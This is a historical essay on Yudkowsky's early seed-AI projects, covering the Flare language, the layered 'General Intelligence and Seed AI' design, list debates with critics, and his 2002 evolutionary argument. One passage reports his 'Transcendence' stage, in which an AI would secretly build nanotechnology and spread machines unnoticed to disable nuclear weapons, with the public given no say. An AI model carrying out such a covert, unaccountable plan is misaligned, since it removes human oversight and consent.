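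Flare, the planned programming language, would store programs and their data in XML, a format that puts every item between named markers and lets items contain other items. Ideally it would store a running program's state the same way. LISP programs are lists, in which an item's meaning often depends on its position, so inserting one item can change the role of those after it. In XML an item's meaning depends on its name, so a program can attach a note to a piece of code without disturbing the rest. Yudkowsky called such a language "annotative". Lenat had found a similar advantage when he replaced Eurisko's lumps of LISP with named slots.

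The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes how the Flare programming language would help a young AI improve code. A function would carry notes giving a test of its performance and any conditions it must obey, such as changing nothing outside itself. When the AI altered the function and ran it, Flare would report any broken condition, and the test would show whether the change had helped. The AI could therefore start experimenting before it could read machine code, and its makers would not have to become experts on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. But the Institute estimated that at least nine-tenths of the work on self-improving AI lay in cognitive science, where a programming language would be little help.

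### The fourteen steps

The timeline moved back and forth between the language and the AI. These are the first eight stages:

| Stage | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Flare Zero | A first version of the language, with 50 to 80 per cent of the intended functionality |
| Aicore One (Chrystalyn) | The crystalline AI, written in Python, an existing language, until Flare was ready |
| Flare One | The complete language, with Aicore helping people to edit and debug programs |
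| Parallel processing | Flare programs that use several processors at once |
| Flare Two | Aicore built into the language, and software libraries turned into domain modules that the AI can use by itself |
| Aicore Two | The AI rewritten in Flare, with the most popular modules in its core and a simple interim goal system |
| Planetary AI Pool | Copies of the AI exchanging heuristics and modules over the Internet |
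| Scalable software | Programs that keep getting better on faster hardware, as Deep Blue did |

Some of these stages were meant to keep the hardware industry growing. Yudkowsky had planned to run the final AI on computers all over the Internet, but gave this up because it would invite regulation and protest. He now needed a supercomputer, and thought companies would build bigger ones only if people kept finding uses for faster machines. He worried that the AI Pool might collect all its easy improvements in two days and then produce nothing interesting.

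The ninth stage was the self-optimizing compiler, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen, another believer in the Singularity. By then, programmers would have written many modules for understanding Flare and other languages. These would let the AI translate a program in any language, even machine code, into readable Flare. It could also treat a Flare program as a prototype and write fast machine code that does the same job. The AI could then keep a slow, heavily annotated version of all its own code to read and study, and a fast version to run.

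Eurisko had failed at this point because it did not understand programming. Yudkowsky was counting on thousands of programmers to supply that understanding, one module at a time. Even so, he did not expect the AI to take off at this stage. He predicted a superbly optimised program with some new tricks, but no new design with a new purpose. This is the architectural bottleneck from his 1998 argument.

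Next, chip makers could sell processors with a thousand small units, since the compiler would adapt existing programs to them. These processors would help, but the plan did not depend on them. In the eleventh stage, Aicore Three, the AI would learn the links between modules instead of having people write them, and Yudkowsky expected its total intelligence to take "a huge leap" as a result. The problem that Gingell had called hand-waving came near the end of the timeline, years after the industry was supposed to be running. Aicore Three would also need a fairly complete and safe goal system, in case it became more intelligent than expected.

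In the twelfth stage, ubiquitous AI, people would program computers by telling them what they wanted in ordinary language. Yudkowsky thought this might be nearly as dangerous as nanotechnology and saw no need to hurry it.

The next stage was Elisson, in which the programmers would explain to the AI every part of itself, from the code to the reasoning behind the design, and try to give it every useful detail of human thought. They would also give it the goal of thinking better, which Yudkowsky defined as representing, predicting and manipulating reality better. He wrote that all the other stages existed to create the largest possible support base for this one. They would supply people, tools and hardware, but the "spark of creativity" still had to come from research that nobody had done.

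In the last stage, Transcendence, the Institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps two million dollars. After the sharp rise in intelligence that Yudkowsky had predicted in 1998, the AI would develop nanotechnology in a small laboratory in the Institute's basement. He guessed this would take a couple of days but admitted he was no expert. Tiny machines would then spread unnoticed until they could disable nuclear weapons. The public would have helped write much of the code but would have no say in whether to go ahead. Yudkowsky wanted engineers to decide, because he considered the deepest questions about the Singularity to be engineering questions and did not trust a board, a government or a vote with them.

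### The dates

Yudkowsky chose 2010 because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. Assuming no special effort and no other breakthrough, he expected AI in about 2020 and at first gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2012. After reports of new breakthroughs and investments, he moved the nanotechnology date to 2010 or earlier. He concluded that AI had to arrive about ten years earlier than it otherwise would, and that finishing in 2005 would be safer still.

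He guessed that Flare Zero would be public within a year of the start, and that Aicore would do something impressive after two or three years and be ready for business a year later. He called these times "wild guesses". He expected few users before the fourth year, which left six years for everything else, and he made no schedule for that part. He thought the project could start with about $100,000, but wanted $300,000 available so it could survive for three years. The first two developers would be himself on Aicore and someone else on Flare. He thought the Institute would need between hundreds of millions and a billion dollars to be confident of reaching the Singularity.

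### From an industry to a private team

The plan lasted eight months. Timelines dates the change to 1 September 2000, five weeks after the Institute's founding. In a note at the top of the document, Yudkowsky wrote that much of it was now obsolete, that an AI industry might be unnecessary, and that the Institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source. A three-stage plan for a private research team to design a seed AI replaced the whole timeline. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, set out in the 2000 rewrite, that might make success possible with fewer resources. The old strategy would be a fallback if the problem proved harder than he now expected.

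He did not explain in the note how the theory reduced the work, but the replacement of the domain modules may be the reason. He had counted on volunteers because each could write a module, or a few functions for one, without understanding the whole mind. The 2000 rewrite replaced the modules with a layered design, which left less for a crowd to write and more that a few people had to get right together. With this change in theory, his estimate of the number of programmers he needed fell from thousands to a single team.

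No program had produced evidence for either figure. In January he had written that a mind was too complex for any one project, and by September he thought one project might be able to build it, but nobody had built even a small part of either design. Money may also have influenced the change, since the Atkinses' support made it possible to pay for a private team, and the plan for an industry had partly been a way to get work done that the Institute could not afford.

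Going private also had drawbacks. Engineers could no longer count on leaving with the code if the board interfered. The commercial stages would have given the modules to programmers who had no stake in the theory and would have dropped a tool that did not work. Without that test, a private team had to find another way to learn that it was wrong.

### What anyone wrote

Aicore seems never to have got past the idea stage. In January 2000 Yudkowsky estimated that he would need at least a month to turn Chrystalyn into a design, and by September he had dropped the strategy it was part of.

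Flare got a little further. At the start of 2000 it had about 500K of private notes but no finished design. It survived the change of strategy because the Institute still wanted better tools, and a programming language could be open source even if the AI was not. In *PROJ*, a message of 16 July, Yudkowsky (2001) released some informal material for programmers and asked for a volunteer leader. He wrote that the project had not started and had no funding.

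Samantha Atkins, a list member, objected at once that XML was designed for moving data between programs and was a crippling basis for anything as complex as an AI. Yudkowsky replied that the existing choices were plain text and LISP. His reply is a better argument for annotation than for XML, since a language could name and annotate its parts in a more compact form.

Eight days after asking for a leader, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *Fwd* the formal launch of Flare under Dmitriy Myshkin, who hoped the language would speed up the Institute's AI work. The Singularity Institute (2001) was still working on the specification and hoped to start coding in late August. It thought Flare would probably not be ready when work on the AI began, so the prototype would have to be written in Python. The project's home page eventually listed a team of five, including Yudkowsky, but still described the language's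 features as "proposed". No working version seems to have followed, and the Institute cancelled the project in 2003.

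## The 2000–2001 rewrite: a mind in layers

Yudkowsky put version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI" online on 18 May 2000. Its theory persuaded him to plan for one private team instead of an AI industry. He kept the 1998 title but replaced the domain modules with a mind made of layers, each supplying the material for the one above.

Yudkowsky gave the shortest account of the layers in April 2001, while defending version 2.2 on the Extropians list. The bottom layer is program code, which makes up the sensory modalities. These are systems like the human visual cortex, and each represents one kind of data and can hold mental images of it. Concepts, such as "green" or "three", come from the modalities. Concepts combine into thoughts, and the mind solves a problem through a series of thoughts.

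Programmers write the code for the modalities, and the AI has to learn most of what lies above them. Yudkowsky had insisted on this in May 2000 because he thought higher layers written directly as code would never be flexible. He accepted that the learning might take time. In version 2.2 he warned that even a perfect copy of a person's inborn abilities might "do nothing but burble for the first year", as babies do. Jim Fehlinger (2001) quoted this passage in *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, a critical message to the list.

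### Seeing code

The design still included the codic cortex, the sense for program code that Yudkowsky had proposed in 1998, as one of the modalities. Two days after the release, Finney told the list that he had never understood it. It reminded him of the watchmakers in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novels, animals that improve a ship's coffee maker by instinct although they have never tasted coffee. Finney thought this was impossible because nobody can improve a device without knowing what it is for. He thought that a part of a mind with no intelligence of its own could only tidy up code a little at a time, which compilers already did. When another member defended the idea, Finney asked again what exactly the cortex would do and how intelligent it would be.

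Yudkowsky answered with the example of a null pointer. A pointer is a number that tells a program where in memory to find something. A null pointer leads nowhere, and a program that follows one usually crashes. A codic cortex would register that an instruction follows a pointer without first checking that it isn't null, as eyes register an edge. It would also register when the rest of the program guarantees that the pointer is never null.

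Yudkowsky thought even this was too crystalline for real perception, presumably because each such fact is simply true or false. He suggested running every line of a program on perhaps a hundred carefully chosen inputs and a thousand random ones, which would give the AI 1,100 results to look at for each line. For example, a line that divides a total by the number of items in a list would give a sensible answer in most runs and fail whenever the list was empty. The AI would perceive the line as this pattern of results.

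The example gave Finney some of what he had asked for, but it does not remove his doubt, because programmers already had tools that could find missing checks. Yudkowsky agreed that a compiler does some of the same things, but he thought the difference lay in the system around the modality, which forms concepts and eventually examines itself. He considered a modality helpless alone, so he denied that a spreadsheet is a "budgetary cortex", however well it represents a budget. Deep Blue has no sense for chess either, because it evaluates single positions and detects nothing about the tree it is searching. Kasparov has no chess cortex, but he has formed powerful concepts about the positions he sees. By this reasoning, a codic cortex is only as useful as the concepts above it, which nobody had built.

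### Why a token is not a concept

A classical AI program represents a light bulb by a single token named "light-bulb". Yudkowsky called such tokens "suggestively named" because the program would run the same way if someone renamed the token "X17" throughout. The token has no inner parts, so the program cannot use it to recognise a light bulb or picture one.

Yudkowsky required a concept to work both for recognizing things and for imagining them. His clearest example, in the milestones he posted in August 2001, is a concept for "three billiard balls". The AI stores a remembered scene with three balls as a prototype. To decide whether a new scene has three balls, it pairs each ball in the scene with one in the prototype. If every ball has exactly one partner, the concept applies. The AI can also recall the prototype when there is nothing to look at, or change an imagined scene until it contains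 three balls.

More abstract concepts come from less abstract ones. After "three billiard balls" the AI might progress to "three sets of four billiard balls", then to "three" in any modality, and finally to "number". Yudkowsky described this in version 2.2 as climbing a "layer cake of ideas" that starts with perception. He thought a mind that lost its senses after this climb would still differ from a classical AI, because its concepts would have developed among other rich concepts. So a concept's meaning depends partly on how the AI acquired it, and a programmer cannot supply that meaning by typing in a definition.

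Yudkowsky used the same idea to explain why expert systems, classical programs meant to reproduce the judgment of specialists, had failed. Programmers often divided these systems' knowledge into "microtheories", each covering one subject. He objected that the rules in a microtheory are high-level advice, useful only to a mind that already knows a great deal. People are born without any experience of butterflies, but they have a visual cortex that lets them see butterflies and remember them.

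He also thought that researchers had misunderstood how people reason. Someone who concludes that canaries have wings may simply have pictured a canary and seen its wings. They can write the reasoning down afterwards as two premises and a conclusion, which ten lines of code can reproduce.

### One thought through the layers

Yudkowsky used the phrase "green hotdog" to show how the layers work together. The listener receives the words one at a time and uses knowledge of grammar and of which meanings are possible to form a structure in which "green" modifies "hotdog". The concept "hotdog" first puts a picture of a hotdog in the visual modality. The concept "green" then changes the picture's colour, leaving an image of a green hotdog spread across the listener's visual cortex.

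Yudkowsky granted that a classical program can roughly represent the structure, but he considered this the least interesting part. He thought most of the power comes from the picture. In an invented example, a person who pictures a green hotdog can judge whether it would be easy to find in long grass, while a program with only the tokens would need someone to have written a rule about colours and backgrounds. He allowed that pure deduction sometimes works, but thought that learning new concepts requires the ability to form images.

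The account does not explain the difficult step of choosing which part of the hotdog to colour green. Many people would picture a green sausage in an ordinary bun. The information needed for that choice might come from the concept "hotdog", from memories of food, or from both.

Yudkowsky's other example, a triangular light bulb, makes this harder. The glass can become triangular, but the metal base still has to screw into a socket, and the filament has to fit inside the new shape. He referred to it when Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer on the list, recommended networks that recall a whole pattern from part of one. The best known are Hopfield networks, whose units adjust to one another until the network settles into a stored pattern. Such a network can complete a half-hidden light bulb, but it has no stored pattern for a triangular one, because nobody has seen one. Yudkowsky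 wrote that Hopfield networks were fine for problems with a single layer but lacked the structure this picture requires. He pointed Broderick to section 2.3.4 of the rewrite, on applying and combining concepts. His objection is fair for simple Hopfield networks, but many neural networks have more than one layer.

### Mindstuff

"Mindstuff" was Yudkowsky's word for the material that makes up the AI's stored concepts. He compared a mind's architecture to a structure of pipes and mindstuff to the liquid that flows through them. He wanted mindstuff that "both human programmers and the AI can understand and manipulate".

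Yudkowsky ruled out neural networks because they are hard to understand, debug or change sensibly. He also ruled out ordinary code, which is readable, because he thought that demanding full readability would lead back to the fragile, crystalline programs of classical AI. He hoped to find something in between that programmers could follow with effort.

Yudkowsky wanted mindstuff to be holistic, so that each concept is the combined result of many small answers. Suppose an AI's concept of a chair consists of a hundred small tests, and it accepts anything that passes sixty. If one test breaks, the count changes by one at most, so only borderline cases are affected. If the concept is instead a definition with five necessary conditions, one broken condition can make the AI reject every chair. He valued this tolerance for errors because it allows growth, since small random changes to a tolerant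 concept produce slightly different concepts and the AI can keep the better ones. Lenat had struggled to get this in Eurisko, where small changes to a heuristic's code usually destroyed it.

The AI would start with crystalline parts that its programmers had written and replace them as it improved. Yudkowsky called self-improvement the "ubiquitous glue" that holds such a mind together. He seems not to have named any existing material that met his conditions, so the design depended on one that still had to be invented.

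Eugene Leitl, another list member, doubted that such a material would be best. In May 2000 he argued that evolutionary processes produce designs that are opaque but typically better than those human programmers write. He mentioned reconfigurable chips on which simulated evolution had produced tangles of feedback loops that did a task with far fewer parts than an engineer would use. Leitl admitted that nobody had yet made this work on very complex tasks. If he was right, an AI with readable mindstuff would have to give up some performance to be able to understand itself.

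### The Law of Pragmatism

Yudkowsky's distrust of neat solutions went beyond crystalline code. The "Law of Pragmatism" in version 2.2 holds that any form of cognition that people can express in mathematics, or implement in a program they can prove correct, is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". The idea may go back to the 1998 draft, whose first section was titled "Pragmatism and allowable methods".

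He justified the law by saying that AI researchers kept mistaking a small mechanism for a complete explanation. He advised them to tattoo "Necessary, But Not Sufficient" on their foreheads and to ask whether a proposed cause is complex enough to explain its effect. The advice is good, but it does not establish the law's stronger claim, because a mechanism that does not explain all of intelligence may still be an important part of it.

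Several parts of Yudkowsky's own design are like this. He modelled the modalities on David Marr's account of vision, which described edge detection mathematically. A codic cortex should perceive facts such as a pointer never being null, which a compiler can sometimes prove. The AI Advantage, which he expected to carry an AI past human level, relied on fast, simple algorithms like Deep Blue's search. The law can survive these examples if it applies only to complete minds, but then it no longer gives a designer a reason to keep mathematics out of the parts.

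The law also created a problem for safety, because if nobody can prove anything about the parts of an AI that matter, nobody can prove that the AI will keep its goals when it rewrites those parts. Yudkowsky later rejected the law.

### What changed from the 1998 draft

| Subject | 1998 draft | 2000–2001 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Basic components | Domain modules, for instance for code, causality and similarity | Sensory modalities |
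| Abstract ideas | Some built into the modules | Learned, starting from the modalities |
| Symbols | A "symbol core" extracted from a set of experiences | Concepts that can recognise things and also produce or change images |
| How parts work together | Interfaces and translators between modules | Concepts acting on the same mental image |
| World-model | The contents of all modules and the links between them | The content of all the AI's beliefs |
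| Program code | Codic cortex | Codic cortex, as one of the modalities |
| Neural networks and evolving programs | "Pattern-catchers", for intuitions and for forming symbols | Mindstuff, partly random but more readable |
| Goals | Interim goal system | A document of their own by June 2001 |

Yudkowsky probably dropped the modules for causality and similarity because each was a hand-written version of an abstract idea, and he now held that a mind has to learn such ideas from below. His objection to microtheories also applies to the modules, at least in part. In 1999 he had defended them by saying that they contained small pieces of program and not knowledge, but a program that decides what counts as a cause contains a theory of causes.

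Layers also gave Yudkowsky a better answer to Gingell, who had called the translators between modules hand-waving. "Green" and "hotdog" need no translator because both act on the same picture. The problem remains for concepts that cover several senses, such as "three", which must apply to billiard balls, sounds and lines of code. Yudkowsky listed solving this as a milestone but gave no method.

Yudkowsky still argued that self-improvement is not circular, because it works on one module at a time. In version 2.0a he supported this argument by writing that human intelligence is the joint work of more than a hundred areas of the brain, each with a different structure, and that their tasks differ in kind from intelligence as a whole. Dan Fabulich quoted this passage to answer Finney, but wrote that he sometimes wondered whether Yudkowsky was only claiming that superhuman AI would be the easy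 part once programmers had written an AI by hand.

The rewrite also required more planning at the start. Yudkowsky warned that a system whose designers forget to allow for expectation, comparison or imagined alternatives may need a new version of every component. For example, a program that can only record where billiard balls are has no place to store where they would go if someone hit them. The details can come later, he wrote, but the potential "has to be there from the beginning". Volunteers who each write one module would find this hard to do, which fits his move to a private team.

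Gingell called version 2.0a a significant improvement but thought that Yudkowsky was still asking people to write too much. He argued that the first program should be the burbling infant itself. Its makers would connect a powerful learning system to raw data, such as image pixels, and let it discover objects, causes and its own body. If that worked, he wrote, the problem of general intelligence would be solved, and improving source code would be "a historical footnote". Fabulich replied that this would take millions of years and many trials unless someone could tell immediately how good each learning system was. Yudkowsky's modalities were a way to save those years by supplying some of what evolution had given people.

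### Fehlinger's objection

Fehlinger called himself an amateur, but he had read a lot about the brain. In April 2001 he told the list that he could not tell which side of an old argument Yudkowsky was on. In his view, the old AI programs took in and produced sentences in a natural or formal language. He thought that Cyc, Lenat's later attempt to record common knowledge in logical form, was probably the last such effort. Its makers had assumed that a net of words could capture the world.

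Newer theories of the brain persuaded him that this was wrong. He relied on the neurobiologist Gerald Edelman and on *Going Inside*, John McCrone's book about consciousness. On their view, language is a kind of shorthand that works because speaker and listener have similar bodies and brains and many of the same experiences. Edelman and his colleague Giulio Tononi gave the example of a Chinese character, which sends the same information to everyone's eyes but has meaning only for people who read Chinese. Most of the meaning comes from what earlier experience has left in the reader's brain.

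Fehlinger sorted his extracts from version 2.2 by the side they seemed to support, and some of his sorting is doubtful. He counted the codic cortex as evidence of the older view, although it is a sense and isn't made of sentences. He did the same with Yudkowsky's praise for Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter that solves analogy puzzles about strings of letters. Copycat reaches its answers through many small competing processes, so it is a poor example of AI by pure logic.

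The extracts that seemed to Fehlinger to support both sides are better evidence. In one, Yudkowsky hoped for mindstuff that programmers and the AI could both understand. In another, he remarked that someone has to write the code for features in an AI that took evolution millions of years to produce. Fehlinger commented that such code may already be too high-level to be mindstuff.

Fehlinger explained the mixture by arguing that Yudkowsky had realised the symbolic approach was in trouble but could not abandon it, because a self-improving AI needs source code for its codic cortex to work on. Fehlinger thought Yudkowsky could not give up self-improvement because he believed the Singularity would save the human race. Yudkowsky had written of a researcher with access to their own "neural source code", and Fehlinger asked what would happen if there was no such thing.

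### What Yudkowsky answered

Yudkowsky replied the same evening that he must be a "post-post-cognitivist". Asked whether his design was symbolic or connectionist (based on neural networks), he answered "a resounding 'No'". He called the choice a false dichotomy that had helped to cripple the field, and used the layers and the green hotdog to explain why.

This deals well with the question about language. In Yudkowsky's account, words call up concepts in the listener, and the concepts produce an image. McCrone had described a word as a token that takes the listener's mind to a particular spot among their memories. The two descriptions are close, so on this point Fehlinger was arguing with someone who largely agreed with him.

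Fehlinger answered two days later that the choice between symbols and networks was not the main issue. He found the layers "too static" and dangerously close to the named tokens that Yudkowsky had rejected. He quoted McCrone at length on the difference between a computer, where a piece of information is separate and stable, and the brain, where it develops over time. According to McCrone, a neuron's output settles only as the whole stack of activity settles, and it reflects the rest of the brain as much as whatever triggered the neuron.

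Yudkowsky objected that the design had four layers above the code, each with behaviour of its own and not just copies of what happened below. This does not address the mutual influence between levels that McCrone had described. The design supported a better reply, that influence runs in both directions because perceptions in a modality can set off a concept and a concept can change the image in the modality. But in his example the changes come one after another, first the hotdog and then the colour, and he did not say whether the layers could adjust to one another at the same time.

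Fehlinger also warned Yudkowsky that his longing for the Singularity might distort his judgment. Yudkowsky replied that it had the opposite effect. He already believed that a successful AI would save humanity, so he had no reason to care which theory of the mind was true, and if the design needed another layer, he would deal with it. This is a sensible attitude to a theory, but his own warning about forgotten features implies that adding a layer could take a great deal of work once someone had built the program. His reply also addresses only part of Fehlinger's warning. Fehlinger suspected him of favouring theories on which an AI could improve itself at all, and Yudkowsky had a strong reason to want one of those to be true.

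He was impatient with the whole debate because he thought people tried to explain far too much with the small part of the mind they understood, whether that was LISP tokens or Hopfield networks. He called the belief that one major trick must be the answer the "Physicist's Paradigm", and was almost as annoyed by the belief that there are only little tricks. He thought a mind needs many major tricks. He ranked the role of symbols among the ten most important things he knew about AI, but not among the top five.

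Neither reply addresses source code, which was Fehlinger's most original point. Yudkowsky's 1999 definition of a seed AI required it to understand its own code. He could have answered that neural networks have source code too, namely the short program that adjusts the numbers. An AI might read and improve this program, but its codic cortex would still be unable to read what the network had learned, which would be most of what the AI knew. Yudkowsky wanted readable mindstuff to avoid this problem, but Fehlinger had given reasons to think that no such material exists.

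### Goals get their own document

Part of the dispute concerned emotion rather than the theory of intelligence. Fehlinger had objected to Yudkowsky's picture of an artificial mind with no political instincts and no tendency to rationalise, which he saw as a wish to get rid of emotion. Yudkowsky first replied that reasoning could serve the useful functions of emotions without the emotions themselves. An emotionless human is stupid, he wrote, but an AI "reasons and chooses in other ways". Six days later he added ten links to new pages about selfishness, observer bias and related subjects, and wrote that he could finally answer the way he had wanted to.

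He had released those pages that day. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) reminded the list that in September he had taken "a bit of time off" from the main paper to write a small one about goals. The small paper had grown to 740K, compared with 360K for everything else. Its subjects included "programmer-affirmed supergoals", which seem to be top-level goals that the AI accepts as probably right because its programmers vouch for them, and wireheading, in which a mind gives itself the feeling or signal of success without achieving anything.

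The pages were still in the same web directory as the rest of "Coding a Transhuman AI". In May Yudkowsky split the document, and in June his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the features and architecture that a benevolent AI would need. This was a large change from 1998, when he had expected that programmers' goals would not last and had relied on the AI to find the right ones itself. He now thought that designers had to take responsibility for its benevolence. His *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* listed seed AI and Friendly AI as separate subjects of the Institute's work.

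Yudkowsky gave the remaining document a new title, "General Intelligence and Seed AI". He seems not to have explained the choice, but he probably wanted the title to match the contents. With the material on goals removed, the document again covered just the two subjects of his May 2000 notice for the Foresight Institute, and the title names them in the same order. It also dropped the word "transhuman", which may have suited a nonprofit looking for donors and colleagues.

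### Milestones for a first program

In August 2001, three months after the split, Yudkowsky explained how a team could start building the design. The programmers would "choreograph" the AI's first thought by choosing the hand-written concepts and the resulting image beforehand. They were not to write code just for that thought, because the aim was to get general machinery to work once. They could then follow the thought through every layer and repair whatever failed.

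The work would then follow three lines. Thoughts would begin as fixed structures with a few blanks to fill in and end up as flexible as grammatical sentences. The programmers would at first choose when a thought occurred, but later the AI's own mental images would trigger one thought after another. The third line, learning concepts, would be the most important test of the theory. The programmers would write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept was obvious and useful. If the AI formed it again unaided, it would have learned a concept. Yudkowsky expected the concept of "number" to be extremely difficult to learn.

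Yudkowsky guessed that an AI could learn noughts and crosses while its thoughts were still fixed structures with blanks. This was the most testable claim he had made about the design, because a team could fail at it within a reasonable time and the failure would count against the theory. A search tree plays the same game perfectly, so the achievement would have been in how the AI did it.

Yudkowsky divided the project into three stages. In the first, the team would build general intelligence while programs like Eurisko's heuristics improved one another in the background without any understanding. In the second, the AI would use its intelligence to redesign itself and begin writing its own machine code. In the third, its skills would reach human level, more through teaching than programming. He thought self-improvement might conceivably run away during any stage, so the structure for Friendliness,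 covered in a separate document, had to be complete before the AI wrote its own machine code or modelled itself creatively.

In February 2002 Harvey Newstrom, a list member, told Yudkowsky that he had shown the work to AI experts at IBM and that they had no idea what it was about. He wrote that most experts who looked at it "just shrug their shoulders and walk away". Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem, but he thought that some of the terms he needed did not exist in AI, and he had borrowed others mostly from brain science. He doubted that anything short of a demonstration would convince the field. Still, he was already writing a paper with references for a more conventional publication, though he suspected it would be harder to read than "plain old informal GISAI".

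## The 2002 paper's starting point: evolution in place of a single principle

The paper Yudkowsky was writing when Newstrom complained to him was a chapter for a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel already admired Yudkowsky's work, and his endorsement of *Creating Friendly AI* calls it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Yudkowsky described the paper as "a requested chapter" in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, an essay from after Goertzel and Pennachin's book came out.

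Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) edited *Artificial General Intelligence* to collect the work of people who were trying to build a general intelligence soon and had no common name for what they did. They contrasted general intelligence with "narrow" programs that play chess or diagnose diseases, and admitted that general AI had a bad reputation, as if its researchers were building perpetual motion machines.

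The Institute's priority was to write internal design documents, so that a team could start as soon as there was money. In February 2002 Yudkowsky called the chapter a "brief" departure from that work. The finished version fills more than a hundred pages of the printed book.

Yudkowsky answered Newstrom's complaint by tying the theory to existing science, though he expected that the average AI researcher would not recognise the terms he took from it. He thought AI had little theory of its own to offer. The day after answering Newstrom, he wrote that he could hardly call anyone in AI a crank, because the field had no accepted theory of intelligence for a crank to contradict.

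### The Integrated Causal Model

He chose evolutionary psychology, the science that explains the human mind as a product of natural selection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* traces the field to the psychologist Leda Cosmides, the anthropologist John Tooby and their colleagues in Santa Barbara, whose book *The Adapted Mind* made it widely known in 1992.

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a chapter of that book, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) attacked what they called the Standard Social Science Model. The model starts from the observation that babies are much the same everywhere, while adults in different societies think and behave very differently. Something constant cannot explain something that varies, the argument goes, so human nature cannot explain adults' mental organisation. Culture must supply it, and infants need only a general ability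 to absorb culture. On this view, the mind is a general-purpose computer that gets its programs from outside.

Their alternative, the Integrated Causal Model, holds that natural selection built the mind as a set of mechanisms, many of them specialised for problems that human ancestors kept meeting, such as choosing a mate, learning a language and cooperating. These mechanisms have content of their own and generate part of human culture. Other people adopt or alter that content through their own mechanisms, and it spreads through the population under local conditions. Culture varies because the same mechanisms receive different information in different places. For example, children in Helsinki and Madurai have the same mechanisms for learning language, but they grow up speaking Finnish in one city and Tamil in the other.

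Yudkowsky used the name "Integrated Causal Model" loosely, for the modern genetic understanding of evolution. He drew on the chapter's account of complex adaptations and its warning against expecting the mind to be simple, but made much less use of the specialised mechanisms. Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, list circuits for friendship, incest avoidance, status, landscape preference and "hundreds of other functions", but an AI has no ancestors who needed them. By then Yudkowsky had also dropped the domain modules of 1998, the part of his design that most resembled such circuits.

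### One whole eye in 3,125 births

A complex functional adaptation is a trait that needs several genetic features working together. Yudkowsky argued that nearly every member of a species must share such a trait. He gave a simplified example with five separate genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each present in 20 per cent of the population. If people inherit these genes independently, the chance that a newborn has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125.

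Selection could do little to make whole eyes more common in this world. Only one in 625 people with the gene for a lens has the other four, so the lens is almost always useless. Real eyes must therefore have evolved in steps. A part that was useful alone spread until nearly everyone had it, and only then could a second part that depended on it spread too. Eventually each gene became close to universal. If 99 per cent of people have each of the five genes, about 95 per cent of newborns have a whole eye.

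Yudkowsky concluded that people share almost all of their complicated machinery and differ only in a "surface froth". He thought AI researchers should study what separates a human from an amoeba and ignore what makes one person slightly smarter than another. People easily overlook what they share, partly because they compete on their differences and partly because they cannot observe the shared machinery in themselves. For example, they can remember a birthday party but not how the brain stored the memory.

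This argument was new in 2002. In 1998, Yudkowsky had granted that all humans have about the same intelligence, which was a reason to expect AIs to stop near that level too. But if he was right about shared machinery, people are similar because they share a design, and their similarity does not show that a different design would stop there.

### Physics envy

Tooby and Cosmides had noticed that psychologists defended general-purpose mechanisms by appealing to parsimony. These psychologists wanted a few principles to explain as much as possible, as in physics. Tooby and Cosmides replied that studying an organism is more like reverse engineering a machine with many different parts, because evolution does not favor simple and general designs.

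Yudkowsky gave the name "physics envy" to the same habit in AI, the search for one simple process that explains all of intelligence. He thought it accounted for most of the field's first fifty years. Physicists win Nobel Prizes for discovering an unknown layer beneath the known ones, he wrote, but everyone knows that the bottom layer of an AI is ones and zeroes. The difficulty is arranging them, just as someone who knows that bicycles are made of atoms still doesn't know how to build one. He also rejected the claim that neural networks had the same parallel architecture as the human brain, since at most they had that of an earthworm's brain.

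The rewrite had already made much the same complaint in its Law of Pragmatism, and in 2001 Yudkowsky had mocked the "Physicist's Paradigm". In 2002 he added the explanation that blank-slate ideas had entered AI from the social sciences. This explanation fits neural networks, which begin with little content, better than it fits symbolic AI. Lenat's Cyc, for example, was not a blank slate, because it held a store of recorded common knowledge.

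Yudkowsky thought that physics envy also stopped projects from borrowing from one another. If every program tests someone's theory of the one essence of intelligence, a program that falls short refutes the theory, and nobody salvages the parts. His example was Eurisko. He allowed that its results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but he considered them unprecedented. Yet later programs had hardly used its self-modifying heuristics, and even Cyc apparently did without them. He was surprised that nobody had at least used such heuristics as an outside tool, for example to tune another program's numerical settings.

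He also guessed at a more ordinary reason for Eurisko's neglect. Search trees, neural networks, simulated evolution and semantic nets (diagrams of named tokens joined by links) each work on their own, and a programmer can build one quickly. Eurisko's source code was not open, and its design was far too complex to rebuild in an afternoon. This seems enough to explain the neglect without physics envy, especially since Lenat had needed years to find a language in which small changes to heuristics made sense.

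### The mind as a supersystem

Yudkowsky replaced the single principle with a supersystem, a whole made of specialised subsystems that depend on one another. He pointed out that the human cerebral cortex has 52 structurally distinct areas in each hemisphere. He compared the parts of a mind to the heart, which helps a person hunt only indirectly, by supplying oxygen to the rest of the body, but which no one can live without. He thought many subsystems of the mind likewise exist to serve other subsystems.

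Yudkowsky went further here than Tooby and Cosmides, whose mechanisms mostly deal with one kind of problem each. A person without the circuit they proposed for landscape preference could presumably still think, but Yudkowsky held that a mind without one of its essential internal functions might not be able to think at all. If he was right, building one part of a mind would reveal little about whether the whole would work. This also protected his theory, because he could blame any partial program's poor results on the missing parts.

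He was careful not to present "supersystem" as the new essence of intelligence. Interdependent parts are intelligent only if they are the right parts doing the right things, and he warned that complexity for its own sake is worse than useless. He repeated his motto from the rewrite, "Necessary but not sufficient", and turned it into advice for designers. They should assume that every problem in AI is harder than it looks, even after allowing for this rule, and should keep working on a problem after they seem to have solved it.

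The claim that intelligence comes from many brain areas working together was already in version 2.0a, but the evolutionary argument for expecting this was largely new. Evolution adds to existing machinery, and a new adaptation can depend on any old one that nearly everyone has. Over time, this produces many parts that need one another.

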